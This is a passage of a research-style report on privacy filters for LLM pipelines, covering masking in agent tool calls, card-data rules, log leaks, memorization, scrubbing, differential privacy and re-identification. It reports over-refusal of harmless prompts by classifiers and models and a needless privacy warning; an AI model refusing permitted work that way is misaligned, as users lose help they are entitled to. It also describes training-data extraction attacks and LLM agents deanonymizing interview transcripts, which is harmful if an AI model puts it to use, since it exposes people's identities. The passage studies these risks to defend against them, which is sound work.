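An operator also has to check where a product masks data and where it restores it. LiteLLM can restore real values in the reply the user sees, and it has a separate mode that masks data sent to MCP tools. That mode is useful if the tool belongs to a third party, but it would make the lookup fail again if applied to the pharmacy's own order system.

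#### Limits of restoring the value

Restoration works when the model only has to pass a value along, but not when it has to reason about the value. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's record and lists similar accounts, which it can't do if the details that make them similar are masked. Salesforce turned masking off for its agents because it added delay, interfered with their planning and, according to many customers, made answers less accurate. The company relies instead on access controls and on contracts that require model suppliers to keep no data. It kept masking on for features such as suggested service replies and record summaries.

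Verifying a customer also requires comparing the details they give with the company's record. In a test transcript in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent accepts a customer after matching their email and billing address to the record. If both copies of the address were masked, the model couldn't tell that "12 Elm Rd" and "12 Elm Road" are the same. In *AOHP* (2026), a design for running agents at the operating system level, a trusted component outside the model holds the real values, compares them, and can ask the user for approval before it releases anything.

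The software that restores values needs rules about where they may go. Otherwise the model could send Dana's home address to a tool that only needs her order number. *ArguShield* (2026) points out that such a call can be valid and complete the task while disclosing too much. Anthropic suggests fixed rules for which data may flow to which tool, and the open-source library in Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines* blocks every release its policy doesn't allow. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) lets an agent refer to part of a hidden value, so that a courier could quote a price based on the city without receiving the street.

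Most of the evidence for restoring values in business tools is product documentation. Anthropic and Ready Tensor explain the mechanism but don't measure how often tasks succeed, and Salesforce gives no figures for the loss of accuracy. None of the three shows measured harm to customers from data that reached a model or from requests that failed.

### Tests of agents with hidden data

The closest measurement is for file paths, which, like order numbers, must be exact for a tool to use them. *SlotGuard* (2026) tested models on 160 tasks that required naming the right file on a user's computer. With generic redaction, no model named the right file, and 70% to 100% of the paths were invalid. With the paper's restorable placeholders, 92.5% to 97.5% of tool calls were valid, close to the rate with unmasked paths. The tasks come from only 40 files, so the exact percentages matter less than the size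 of the gap.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested support agents in a simulated shop by replacing random sentences from the customer with "[inaudible]". Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, completed 45.4% of tasks in the mildest of three conditions and about 38% in the other two. This test only roughly approximates a privacy filter. Most sentences contain no identifier, and the researchers never hid the customer's opening message. An agent that missed an order number could also ask for it again, whereas a filter would remove it every time.

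Agents can also fail because they have too few identifiers. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer with the same name and ZIP code to a simulated shop whose lookup tool returns only one record. Even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong person's account. Both models always opened a second page of results when the lookup showed one in a separate test, so the error was not due to carelessness. If Ardmore had two Dana Whitfields, the street address would tell them apart, and a filter that removed it would make this error more likely.

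*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that masking private parts of the screen lowered task success for agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. Masking only the private details that the task did not require recovered only some of the loss, largely because the detector masked some necessary details by mistake and missed some private ones.

A test that counts only leaks would rank blocking first, because an agent that does nothing can't disclose anything. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) avoids this by first scoring usefulness, as the cube root of the product of three scores: the task's outcome, the share of necessary steps the agent carried out, and the delivery of necessary facts to the tools allowed to have them. An agent that never gives the order tool an order number scores zero on delivery and therefore zero overall.

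### Summaries and other tasks with incidental identifiers

The pharmacy's managers may want a weekly summary of complaints. "A customer's parcel went to an old address" is enough detail for that summary, so redaction removes almost nothing they need.

Real prompts contain a lot of incidental detail. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) sorted details in a set of WildChat prompts by whether software could remove them, could make them more general, or had to keep them. Of 152 names, 135 could be removed, 6 could be made more general and 11 had to stay. So did 21 of 237 places. Ages had to stay more often, in 4 of 22 cases, but that sample is small.

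Removing all personal data makes answers less useful when the user's question depends on some of it. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on questions about 200 descriptions of people. With all personal data masked, the answers scored 0.52 out of 1 for usefulness, a measure based on how well they matched the answers to the unmasked text. When software worked out which details the question didn't need and masked only those, usefulness was 0.89 and 83% of the personal data remained hidden. An operator can get part of this benefit by setting rules for each task, because a summary can leave out a customer's old address that a courier booking needs.

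### Letters, resumes and other personal text

Blocking works worst for personal text such as letters, which nearly always name someone. A user who wants a letter to a landlord translated would have to delete the landlord's name and both addresses, then type them back into the translation.

A filter can automatically replace names and addresses with placeholders before translation and restore them afterward. This usually works well, since a translator mostly copies these details unchanged, but it can cause errors in languages where names change form. In Polish, a letter "to Anna" needs the form "Anny", so a filter that restores "Anna" makes the sentence ungrammatical. The model may also need to know whether a person is a man or a woman to choose the right word endings, and [PERSON_1] doesn't indicate which.

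A model editing a resume doesn't need the applicant's name, phone number or street address, but it does need the employers and dates. If the filter replaces every date with a placeholder, the model can't put the jobs in order or notice a two-year gap. If the employers and dates are left in, they may identify the applicant even without the name and contact details. Little research has measured how much filtering harms the editing. Yashwant and colleagues' resume study left the effect of placeholders on the model's output for later work.

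The user's own choice matters more in everyday tasks than in customer service. Someone editing their own resume has chosen to show it to the model and intends to send it to strangers. A warning, or an offer to hide the contact details, respects that choice better than a refusal. Someone else's letter is different because its writer made no such choice.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A language model pipeline can refuse a request such as "Write a birthday message for my colleague Ruth Cole" even without a separate privacy filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between refusals by a classifier that checks the input, by the model itself, and by a filter on the finished reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the provider's classifier stopped 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the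 model refused another 6.2%. About three quarters of the refusals therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have prevented those.

Those prompts test general caution rather than caution about personal data. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) is more relevant. It audited commercial assistants that store information about their users. The assistants refused most often when the question concerned identifiers (31.3%) and rarely when it concerned preferences (4.8%). But the audit was designed to find leaks, so many of those refusals were correct. Neither study measures how often assistants refuse harmless personal requests, and the birthday message remains an untested example.

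Masking might provoke a needless warning. In a sample exchange in LiteLLM's manual, the filter masks a card number and an email address in a user's message. The model receives only placeholders, but it replies that it can see a card number and an email address and recommends not sharing them. Such a reply would confuse a customer whose support agent had just asked for an email address. The exchange is a vendor's illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

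### Card numbers

Strict rules suit payment card data better than most other information handled in customer service. According to Weber's (2026) summary, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, lets a business store the card number if it keeps as little data as possible and makes the number unreadable. Once the bank has authorized the payment, the business may not store the data that proves the payer has the card, even in encrypted form. This data consists of the three- or four-digit verification code, the PIN, and the full contents of the magnetic stripe or its equivalent on the chip.

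The ban applies even to a business that holds no card numbers. The standard's publisher, the PCI Security Standards Council, explains that criminals could take a verification code from one shop and a card number from another, and match them by the customer's email address. The bank would then find it harder to tell a fraudulent payment from a real one.

The standard also forbids sending unprotected card numbers by email, text message or chat (PCI SSC, 2025). A shop may ask for card details in a chat if it secures the chat system to the same standard. If Dana typed her verification code into the pharmacy's chat, the saved transcript would still hold it after the payment, which the standard forbids. The filter therefore has to act before the software saves the message.

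A purchase can go ahead without giving the model the card number. Suppose Dana wants to reorder her father's medicine. The assistant can send her to a payment page, where she types the card details directly into the payment company's system. The pharmacy gets back a payment token, a value that stands for the card, and the model receives only confirmation that the payment succeeded. Next time, the model can call the payment tool to charge the saved card, which doesn't require a verification code if the customer has agreed to keep the card on file. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* recommends considering payment tokens or single-use card numbers for AI systems, and suggests limits on how much can be spent, where and for how long.

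The standard restricts storing and sending card data, but it doesn't require the assistant to refuse the whole message. A filter could remove the number, leave Dana's question intact and add a link to the payment page. The assistant must not repeat the number in its reply, which matches PCI SSC's advice to staff who receive a card number without asking for it. The council also suggests shortened card numbers for AI systems that don't need the full one, so a filter that blocks "the card ending in 4821" is stricter than the council's guidance.

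## Which leaks filters stop in logs, tools, training data and outputs

A filter can keep a message from the model while another part of the same system saves the message in full. The filter's value therefore has to be judged separately for each route personal data can leak through.

### Prompts and logs

Suppose Dana Whitfield's pharmacy uses Amazon Bedrock to block names and has also turned on invocation logging, which saves a record of each request. The guardrail stops her message about the lost parcel, but according to AWS, the log's input field always contains the original request.

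| Place | What it holds after the block |
|---|---|
| The model | Nothing |
| Dana's screen | The pharmacy's fixed notice |
| The invocation log | The whole message, including her father's illness |
| The result returned to the pharmacy's software | "Dana Whitfield", as the matched text |

A message stopped by a strict guardrail can still be stored in the log, because the guardrail controls what reaches the model and the log records what the user sent. Blocking may increase the number of copies. If Dana tries three times, deleting one detail before each retry, the log will hold three versions of her complaint, including the complete original.

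AWS recommends a separate masking feature for its log service, which the pharmacy would have to set up itself. OpenAI's code library carries a similar risk because its personal-data check returns every detected value in clear text beside the masked message. A developer who saves those results to count detections will build up a file of customers' email addresses and social security numbers. Saving only the type of data and the time would be enough for the count.

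In this example, the block prevents the model from using or repeating Dana's details, but pharmacy staff who can read the log, or an intruder who steals it, can still see them.

### Tool calls and retrieved documents

Bedrock's filter also does not scan the arguments a model writes for a tool, the results the tool returns, or the tool descriptions the developer supplies. AWS gives the example of a model that passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file. The address goes into the file unmasked, even if the operator has set the guardrail to mask email addresses.

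If Dana has logged in and writes only "Where is my parcel?", her message passes the filter. The agent then looks up her order, and the model receives her name, address and medicines unchecked. Bedrock can still scan the final reply, but by then the model may have sent the data to a courier or another outside service. To prevent this, the pharmacy's own software would have to check each tool call before running it and each result before passing it to the model.

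The manual shows that the gap exists but not how often data escapes through it. The evidence is better for documents that an assistant retrieves. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant that runs entirely on a government agency's own machines and draws on 15,073 past support tickets. The developers replaced usernames, project codes and other identifiers with placeholders before the assistant could search the tickets. One pass made 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets.

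The assistant's answers did better on the developers' evaluation after masking. Before, it sometimes copied a past applicant's real values into its answer. With placeholders in the tickets, it wrote a template for the user to fill in. The filter prevented disclosure to another user and also helped with the task, because the old values were useless to the new user.

The developers found no remaining identifiers of the kinds their patterns targeted, but that check could not detect other kinds. They also mistakenly let two common Romanian words into the list of usernames, and the software masked those words everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages. The developers now limit how often a supposed username may appear, since one found in more than 1,000 tickets is almost certainly an ordinary word.

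### How researchers measure memorization

Training data can leak through the model itself. A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, and it sometimes memorizes a passage and can reproduce it. Researchers measure this with extraction tests, in which they prompt the model many times and check each piece of personal data in its replies against the training data. They may use an empty prompt, the opening words of a training document, or a question about a named person.

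Checking outputs against the training data is essential because, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out, a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. The same study gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 blank email headers. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses that appeared in its training data, which included the Enron emails.

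Even a verified match may be a guess based on details in the prompt. If a prompt mentions Dana Whitfield and her employer's web address, a model could produce her work email by combining the two. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* Their basic measure is the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143 and the answer is the phone number 555-0142, the first six of the answer's seven digits match, for a score of 0.86.

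Luo and colleagues tested multilingual models on text in 32 languages. Given the words that preceded an identifier in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The prompts for the recovered email addresses had an average overlap score of 0.90. When they counted only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to almost zero.

They conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated the memorization of personal data. That is persuasive for tests that supply a name and ask for an email address, but it can't explain the results from blank headers, which contained nothing to copy. Repetition may explain the difference, since an address in a company's email archive can appear in hundreds of messages.

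In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text and inserted passages, including biographies, up to 256 times each. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the collection. A password that appears once is therefore more likely to be memorized in a small collection than in a large one.

This makes fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller, specialized dataset, a particular concern for businesses with their own customer records. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical conversations containing invented personal details. An attacker who knew only a person's name and had 50 guesses found the right email address 15.9% of the time. The same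 attack succeeded 7.9% of the time on the model before fine-tuning, so about half of the success was guesswork and the rest came from fine-tuning. The success rate for dates of birth was only 0.2%.

### Scrubbing the training data

Scrubbing means removing or masking personal data before training. It appeared almost perfect in an early test by Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), reported in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, released in 2019, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then sampled about 15,000 passages from the model. They compared scrubbing with differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record.

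| Training | Identifiers recovered | Right answer picked from 100 candidates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23% | 70% | 9 |
| Differential privacy | 3% | 8% | 14 |
| Scrubbing | 0% | 1% | 16 |
| Both | 0% | 1% | 16 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 9 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Much of the increase after scrubbing is intended, because a scrubbed model can't predict names. Masking the identifiers in the unprotected model's output also raised its perplexity, from 9 to 14.

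The zero for scrubbing is less impressive than it looks because Lukas and colleagues used the same named-entity software to scrub the training text and to find leaks in the output. If the software missed an unusual surname in a court case, the name stayed in the training data, and the software would probably miss it again if the model repeated it. The researchers acknowledge this problem and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage.

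#### Facts that scrubbing leaves behind

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, avoided this circularity by planting secrets they could recognize without a detector. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each with a made-up drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They inserted the planted records between 1 and 64 times, fine-tuned two models, and measured how readily each model predicted the drug.

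OpenAI's Privacy Filter masked names, addresses and other identifiers in the records but left the drugs in. Models trained on the filtered records generally predicted the drugs about as readily as models trained on the originals. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, so they had no obvious reason to make the filter look bad.

The filter didn't malfunction, because it has no category for drugs. Planted copies made up almost a third of the training set, far more than a real secret would. One of the tests also gave the drug's first letter along with the patient's name, so a model might have answered from the letter without connecting the drug to anyone. The study shows that scrubbing leaves other facts that a model can memorize, but not that a reader could tell whose facts they are. The danger is greater when a remaining fact points to a person. For example, a model trained on Dana's redacted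 complaint could still repeat the remark about the only vet in Ardmore.

Rewriting gave better results. A language model, instructed to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones, rewrote each record. Models trained on the rewritten records revealed much less about the drugs, even those planted 64 times, and predicted unseen records nearly as well as models trained on the originals.

But rewriting can introduce false facts. In the study's example, the rewriter replaces a made-up drug with imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. That error would barely affect a model's score on predicting typical records, but it might matter a great deal to a doctor using the model. Like a prompted detector, the rewriter also has to read every original record.

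#### What scrubbing does to the model's answers

Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed their medical and legal conversations with Presidio. The tool left nearly half of the location mentions in place and masked some medication quantities as dates of birth.

When a task required personal details that the user or a retrieved document had supplied, the scrubbed models often wrote a placeholder such as PERSON instead. They avoided this in 64.3% of such medical exchanges and 84.8% of legal ones, while models trained on the original text always avoided it. Standard measures of text quality barely changed. A pharmacy assistant fine-tuned on redacted chats could therefore address Dana as PERSON, even with no filter running.

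#### Effects on other people's data

Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text with Enron email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They gave each model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and counted the addresses in its replies. They then deleted those addresses from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the prompts.

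The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. After four rounds, the prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Fine-tuning is slightly random, so the researchers trained five more models with nothing deleted. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than those five did.

The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily. Borkar and colleagues suggest that these addresses were close to the memorization threshold and crossed it once the others were removed.

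In another of their experiments, however, a model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while one trained on half revealed 57. The addresses in both training sets also generally became easier to extract when the researchers added others. Removing most of the addresses from a collection should therefore reduce leakage overall, though it may expose a few people who were safe before. Because of that risk, an operator has to repeat extraction tests after each change to the data, even if the previous version of the model passed.

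### Masking a few identifiers and dropping documents with many

A rule that masks a few detections but blocks text with many can also work on training data. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens whose creators searched web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They replaced each one with a placeholder on pages that had five or fewer, and removed pages that had six or more.

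They reasoned that a page full of phone numbers and email addresses probably contains other personal data that the patterns can't detect. A membership list, for example, might also give home addresses and dates of birth. A high number of detections therefore suggests that the detector has missed something, which is also the best argument for blocking.

In the portion taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the rule masked parts of about 200 pages in a million and removed another 10. Zero tolerance would have removed all 210 with almost no loss, because no user was waiting for them and the web has plenty of other pages. A hospital that applied the same policy to its referral letters would have almost none left to train on.

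Those low figures may also mean that the patterns missed a lot, since so many websites list a contact address. The rule has no category for names, street addresses or illnesses, so Dana's complaint would have gone into the collection unchanged. The cutoff of six is a judgement, and in describing the rule, its creators did not report how much it reduced memorization.

### Filtering the model's replies

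One kind of output filter compares each reply with the training data and blocks exact repetition. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that does this as the model writes. Before each token is added, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. If it would, the filter makes the model choose a different token.

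The filter stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that always matches stored items but occasionally also matches items that were never stored. The researchers covered 800 gigabytes of text with a 1.6-gigabyte table.

The filter stopped every exact copy it was designed to stop, but the models still produced near-copies. When the filter forced a model to change one token, the model might misspell a word, alter the spacing or write "&" for "and", then continue the memorized passage. The filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a similar weakness. It blocked a famous piece of code from a computer game, but when researchers gave the variables French names in the prompt, Copilot reproduced the code with those names.

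Personal data is even harder to protect this way because it survives paraphrase. "Her father takes medicine for Parkinson's" discloses as much as Dana's original words. A phone number can also be shorter than ten tokens, so the model could repeat it in a new sentence without a match. To save space, the researchers stored only sequences that appeared at least ten times in the training data, so the filter would not have protected a complaint that appeared once.

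#### A newer test with a language model as the filter

In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on reports about cyberattacks and then tried to extract details from it. Without protection, they recovered between 12% and 22% of the items in each category, such as email addresses, IP addresses and software versions. They then added two checks using GPT-4o mini, one to refuse suspicious prompts and one to rewrite replies to remove sensitive details.

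With both checks, no email or IP addresses from the training data appeared in the replies. Leakage of software versions fell from about 20% to between 5% and 7%. Presidio did less well, partly because it missed addresses written in altered forms such as "192(.)168". OpenAI's library can check for addresses hidden in certain encodings, but this check is off by default.

With GPT-4o mini, the prompt check wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts on one dataset and 10.0% on the other. With a smaller open model, it wrongly refused 3.6% and 22.5%. The GPT-4o mini check also let through 4% to 10% of the harmful prompts, so the second check was necessary. Together, the two checks added an average of 2.3 seconds to each request.

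The leakage figures probably include some guesses, because they cover port numbers, which identify services on a computer. One of these is port 80, the standard port for websites, which a model can write without having memorized a confidential report.

#### Public and invented details

The rewriting check removed every detail of the chosen types, whether it was memorized, public or invented. In the researchers' example, a list of an attacker's IP addresses becomes "several IP addresses". A security team needs the addresses to block the attacker, and they came from public reports. The researchers rated the rewritten text as 96% to 98% similar in meaning to the original, but that score hardly reflects this loss. They did not count how many of the removed details were harmless.

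*ReCoPII* (2026), a collection of 1,857 Korean documents labelled according to context, gives an idea of how common harmless details can be.

| Type | To mask | To keep | Share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,233 | 1,653 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,035 | 1,851 | 64% |
| Names | 2,667 | 58 | 2% |

A filter that found and masked every email address in these documents would be wrong more often than right, but one that did the same for names would almost always be right. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the collection, and another operator's could be very different. Still, they show that a rule based only on the type of information can work well for one type and badly for another.

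Filters also flag details that the model invents. If the pharmacy's assistant makes up an email address for the complaints office, the detector will mark it as it would a customer's address. Removing it does no harm, since the address is wrong, but the operator may mistake this for a prevented privacy leak. A count of blocked replies therefore overstates how many leaks the filter prevented unless someone checks the details against real records.

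### Controls that act elsewhere

Some controls don't depend on recognizing personal data at all, so they also protect details that a detector would miss.

| Control | Leak it addresses | What remains exposed | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Theft or misuse of old logs | Recent logs; anything already used for training | Reasoning |
| Access limits | Reading by unauthorised staff | Data open to authorised staff and stolen accounts | Reasoning |
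| Local models | Exposure to an outside provider | Local logs; disclosure to other users | Follows from the design |
| Larger training collection | Memorization | Passages repeated many times | Experiment |
| Differential privacy | Memorization of single records | Facts repeated across records | Mathematical guarantee and experiments |

If the pharmacy deletes its logs after 30 days, a thief can take at most a month of Dana's messages, including the remark about the only vet. This limit holds if the deletion also covers backups and copies in other systems. That is an assumption about how the pharmacy operates, and unlike an extraction rate, no test result supports it. The same is true of a rule that only two engineers may read the logs.

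Running the model locally removes the outside provider without relying on a detector, but it doesn't stop one user from seeing another's data. The government agency in the *RAGAL* study kept everything on its own machines and still had to mask its tickets.

Wei and colleagues recommend mixing sensitive text into a larger training collection and placing it early in training. Early placement can help because their models could forget passages that did not come up again. Borkar and colleagues found that this forgetting isn't dependable, since some addresses that couldn't be extracted at first became extractable after the model trained on similar names. When the researchers removed text with overlapping names from the later training, 167 of 177 such addresses stayed hidden. Placing personal data early may therefore fail if a business later fine-tunes the model on its own customer list.

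#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that scrubbing can't. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the training method. For any set of possible resulting models *O*, the method must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing Dana's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The software limits how far each record can change the model at each step, then adds random noise.

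Lukas and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used an ε of 8 in their main tests. This is a weak guarantee, because it allows an outcome to be nearly 3,000 times (e^8 ≈ 2,981) as likely with Dana's record as without it. The measured protection was much better. Differential privacy cut the recovery of identifiers from 23% to 3% in the older study, and in the newer one it kept the planted drugs hard to predict even when a record appeared 64 times. The formal guarantee for 64 copies would be weaker still, so the evidence for that protection is experimental.

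Differential privacy makes the model less capable. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it ranked below most of the other training methods, including rewriting, at predicting medical records.

Differential privacy's guarantee also applies to each record separately, so it may not protect a fact that appears in several. If Dana, her brother and a neighbour all write to the pharmacy about her father's Parkinson's, differential privacy limits what the model learns from each message. The model could still learn about his illness from the three together, and might then reveal it to anyone who asked about him.

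## Identifying people from text that has been filtered

Few indirect identifiers single someone out as sharply as "the only vet in Ardmore", but several weaker ones together can have the same effect.

### How ordinary details narrow a population

Suppose Dana had instead told the pharmacy that she was a 43-year-old woman in Ardmore, had moved in the past year, and had a father with Parkinson's disease. The table uses invented proportions and assumes the details are independent.

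| Detail | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Ardmore | | 25,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 12,500 |
| Is 43 | 1 in 80 | 156 |
| Moved house in the past year | 1 in 10 | 16 |
| Has a father with Parkinson's | 1 in 50 | 0.3 |

On average, 0.3 other women would fit the description, so Dana would be the only match about 73% of the time. Most detectors would mark little beyond the town and perhaps the age.

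An attacker who has a unique description of someone still needs a source that connects the details to a name, such as property records, a local newspaper or a neighbour's memory. Business listings would name the only vet in Ardmore, but few public sources record whose father is ill.

### Measuring risk instead of recall

Recall counts every identifier equally, although some reveal far more than others. If a filter removes someone's state, gender and marital status but misses their date of birth, its recall is 75% even though it missed the most revealing of the four. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations, and most ZIP codes have fewer residents than that.

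*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk of re-identification that remains after filtering. The researchers drew profiles from US census data, added invented names and contact details, and had GPT-4.1 write texts that mentioned one direct and five indirect identifiers. After each tool filtered the texts, a language model guessed the identifiers. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to give a more than 20% chance of picking the right person from the US population.

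| Tool | Identifiers in standard form | Identifiers in unusual form | Identifiers only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure detector | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 26% | 58% | 19% |

When identifiers were in standard form, the tools usually caught the direct ones, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones. Azure did best partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. The percentages overstate the risk for ordinary messages, because the researchers chose people whose five indirect identifiers were already almost enough to single them out.

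They also tested a method in which one model tries to infer personal details and another rewrites the text until the first no longer can. When the researchers told the rewriter which 15 types of identifier to hide, the attacker re-identified 2% of people from identifiers in standard form. When they listed only five of the 15, the figure was 44%. An operator seldom knows in advance which details will matter, and is unlikely to list one like "only vet".

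### "A False Sense of Privacy"

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker who already knows whose record they want could learn from a filtered dataset. The data were real chatbot conversations from WildChat and patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of questions from American medical licensing exams.

The test had four steps:

1. A language model split each original record into single facts.
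2. The researchers picked three facts at random and reworded them, to represent what an acquaintance might know.
3. Search software looked for the filtered record that best matched the three facts.
4. A language model checked how many of the original facts that record still supported, with partial credit for close matches.

The researchers also measured how useful the filtered MedQA records were, by having a small model answer the exam questions from them.

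| Version of the MedQA records | Information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% |
| After Azure's detector | 74% | 67% |
| After repeated rewriting by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic, differential privacy with ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| Synthetic, differential privacy with ε = 3 | 8% | 41% |
| No patient description | | 44% |

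Azure's detector reduced the information recovered by only 11 percentage points. The search still found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the originals. The attacker could have inferred about 20% of a record from the three facts alone, so most of the 74% recovered came from the filtered text.

The researchers made the synthetic records by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the originals. Each new record started from the same exam question and answer as an original, which probably helped the attacker, because the question reveals part of the patient's condition. On WildChat, where GPT-2 wrote without such a starting point, the attacker recovered 17%. The attacker recovered 74% from WildChat text filtered with Azure's detector, the same as for MedQA.

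Differential privacy protected the records much better. Even at an ε of 1,024, which gives almost no formal guarantee, the attacker learned less than the three facts alone would have revealed. But the resulting records were so poor that the model answered more questions correctly with no patient description at all. One record described a man in good general health with no abnormalities on examination, then listed several abnormalities. Xin and colleagues say newer methods of private text generation may do better than the one they tested.

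The 74% is a share of information, not of people. In the test, the attacker already knows who the person is and always has a record to find. The test doesn't measure how often a stranger could name the person in a record, and for MedQA nobody could, because the patients are fictional. MedQA's exam questions also contain few names or addresses, so the detector had little to remove. Much of what it left was symptoms and test results, which a medical researcher would want to keep.

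A curious acquaintance still poses a real danger. A neighbour who knows that Dana's father is a retired welder, broke his hip in March and became confused in hospital might find his record in a published dataset and read the rest of it. The figures could also underestimate the risk, since a better search method might recover more.

### Anthropic's interview transcripts

Researchers have also identified people from real filtered text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model found 24 that discussed published work, and a second model searched the web for the publications.

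The model rated seven of the matches it found "very high" in confidence. Li compared each transcript with the publication, checking methods, results, timelines and the make-up of the team, and accepted six, which is 25% of the interviews Li tried and 5% of all the scientists. Some of the publications were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

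Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists with a different system. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged nine correct. The other two people it named had academic careers that contradicted the transcripts. Neither team could confirm its matches, because Anthropic has not published the participants' names.

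In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Consistency is weaker evidence than a confirmed name, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The rate was higher for scientists than for other workers, probably because scientists publish detailed descriptions of their work.

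Li reported the problem to Anthropic. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had criticized colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, so being named could embarrass them.

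#### Filtering the transcripts again

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether more filtering would have helped. They started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an attacker could link to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. This is a looser standard than the one used for the 43 matches. They filtered the interviews in several ways and tried three attacking models on each version.

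| Filter | Interviews still identified, of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40, depending on the attacker |
| Earlier rewriting method, with a fixed list of eight attributes | 10 to 12 |
| Rewriting that first looks for clues specific to each interview | 0 to 7 |

The best method first searches the web to find which details could identify the speaker, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. It preserved 72% to 76% of the information that the researchers thought an analyst would want. That may be acceptable for a study of attitudes to AI, but a doctor could hardly work from a note missing a quarter of its content.

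Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true names of the people in those interviews, so Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews about real people. They chose people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and they left names out of the transcripts. The five best attackers each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

The researchers then picked 143 transcripts that at least one of 12 attackers had identified and filtered them with Presidio. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a span of years.

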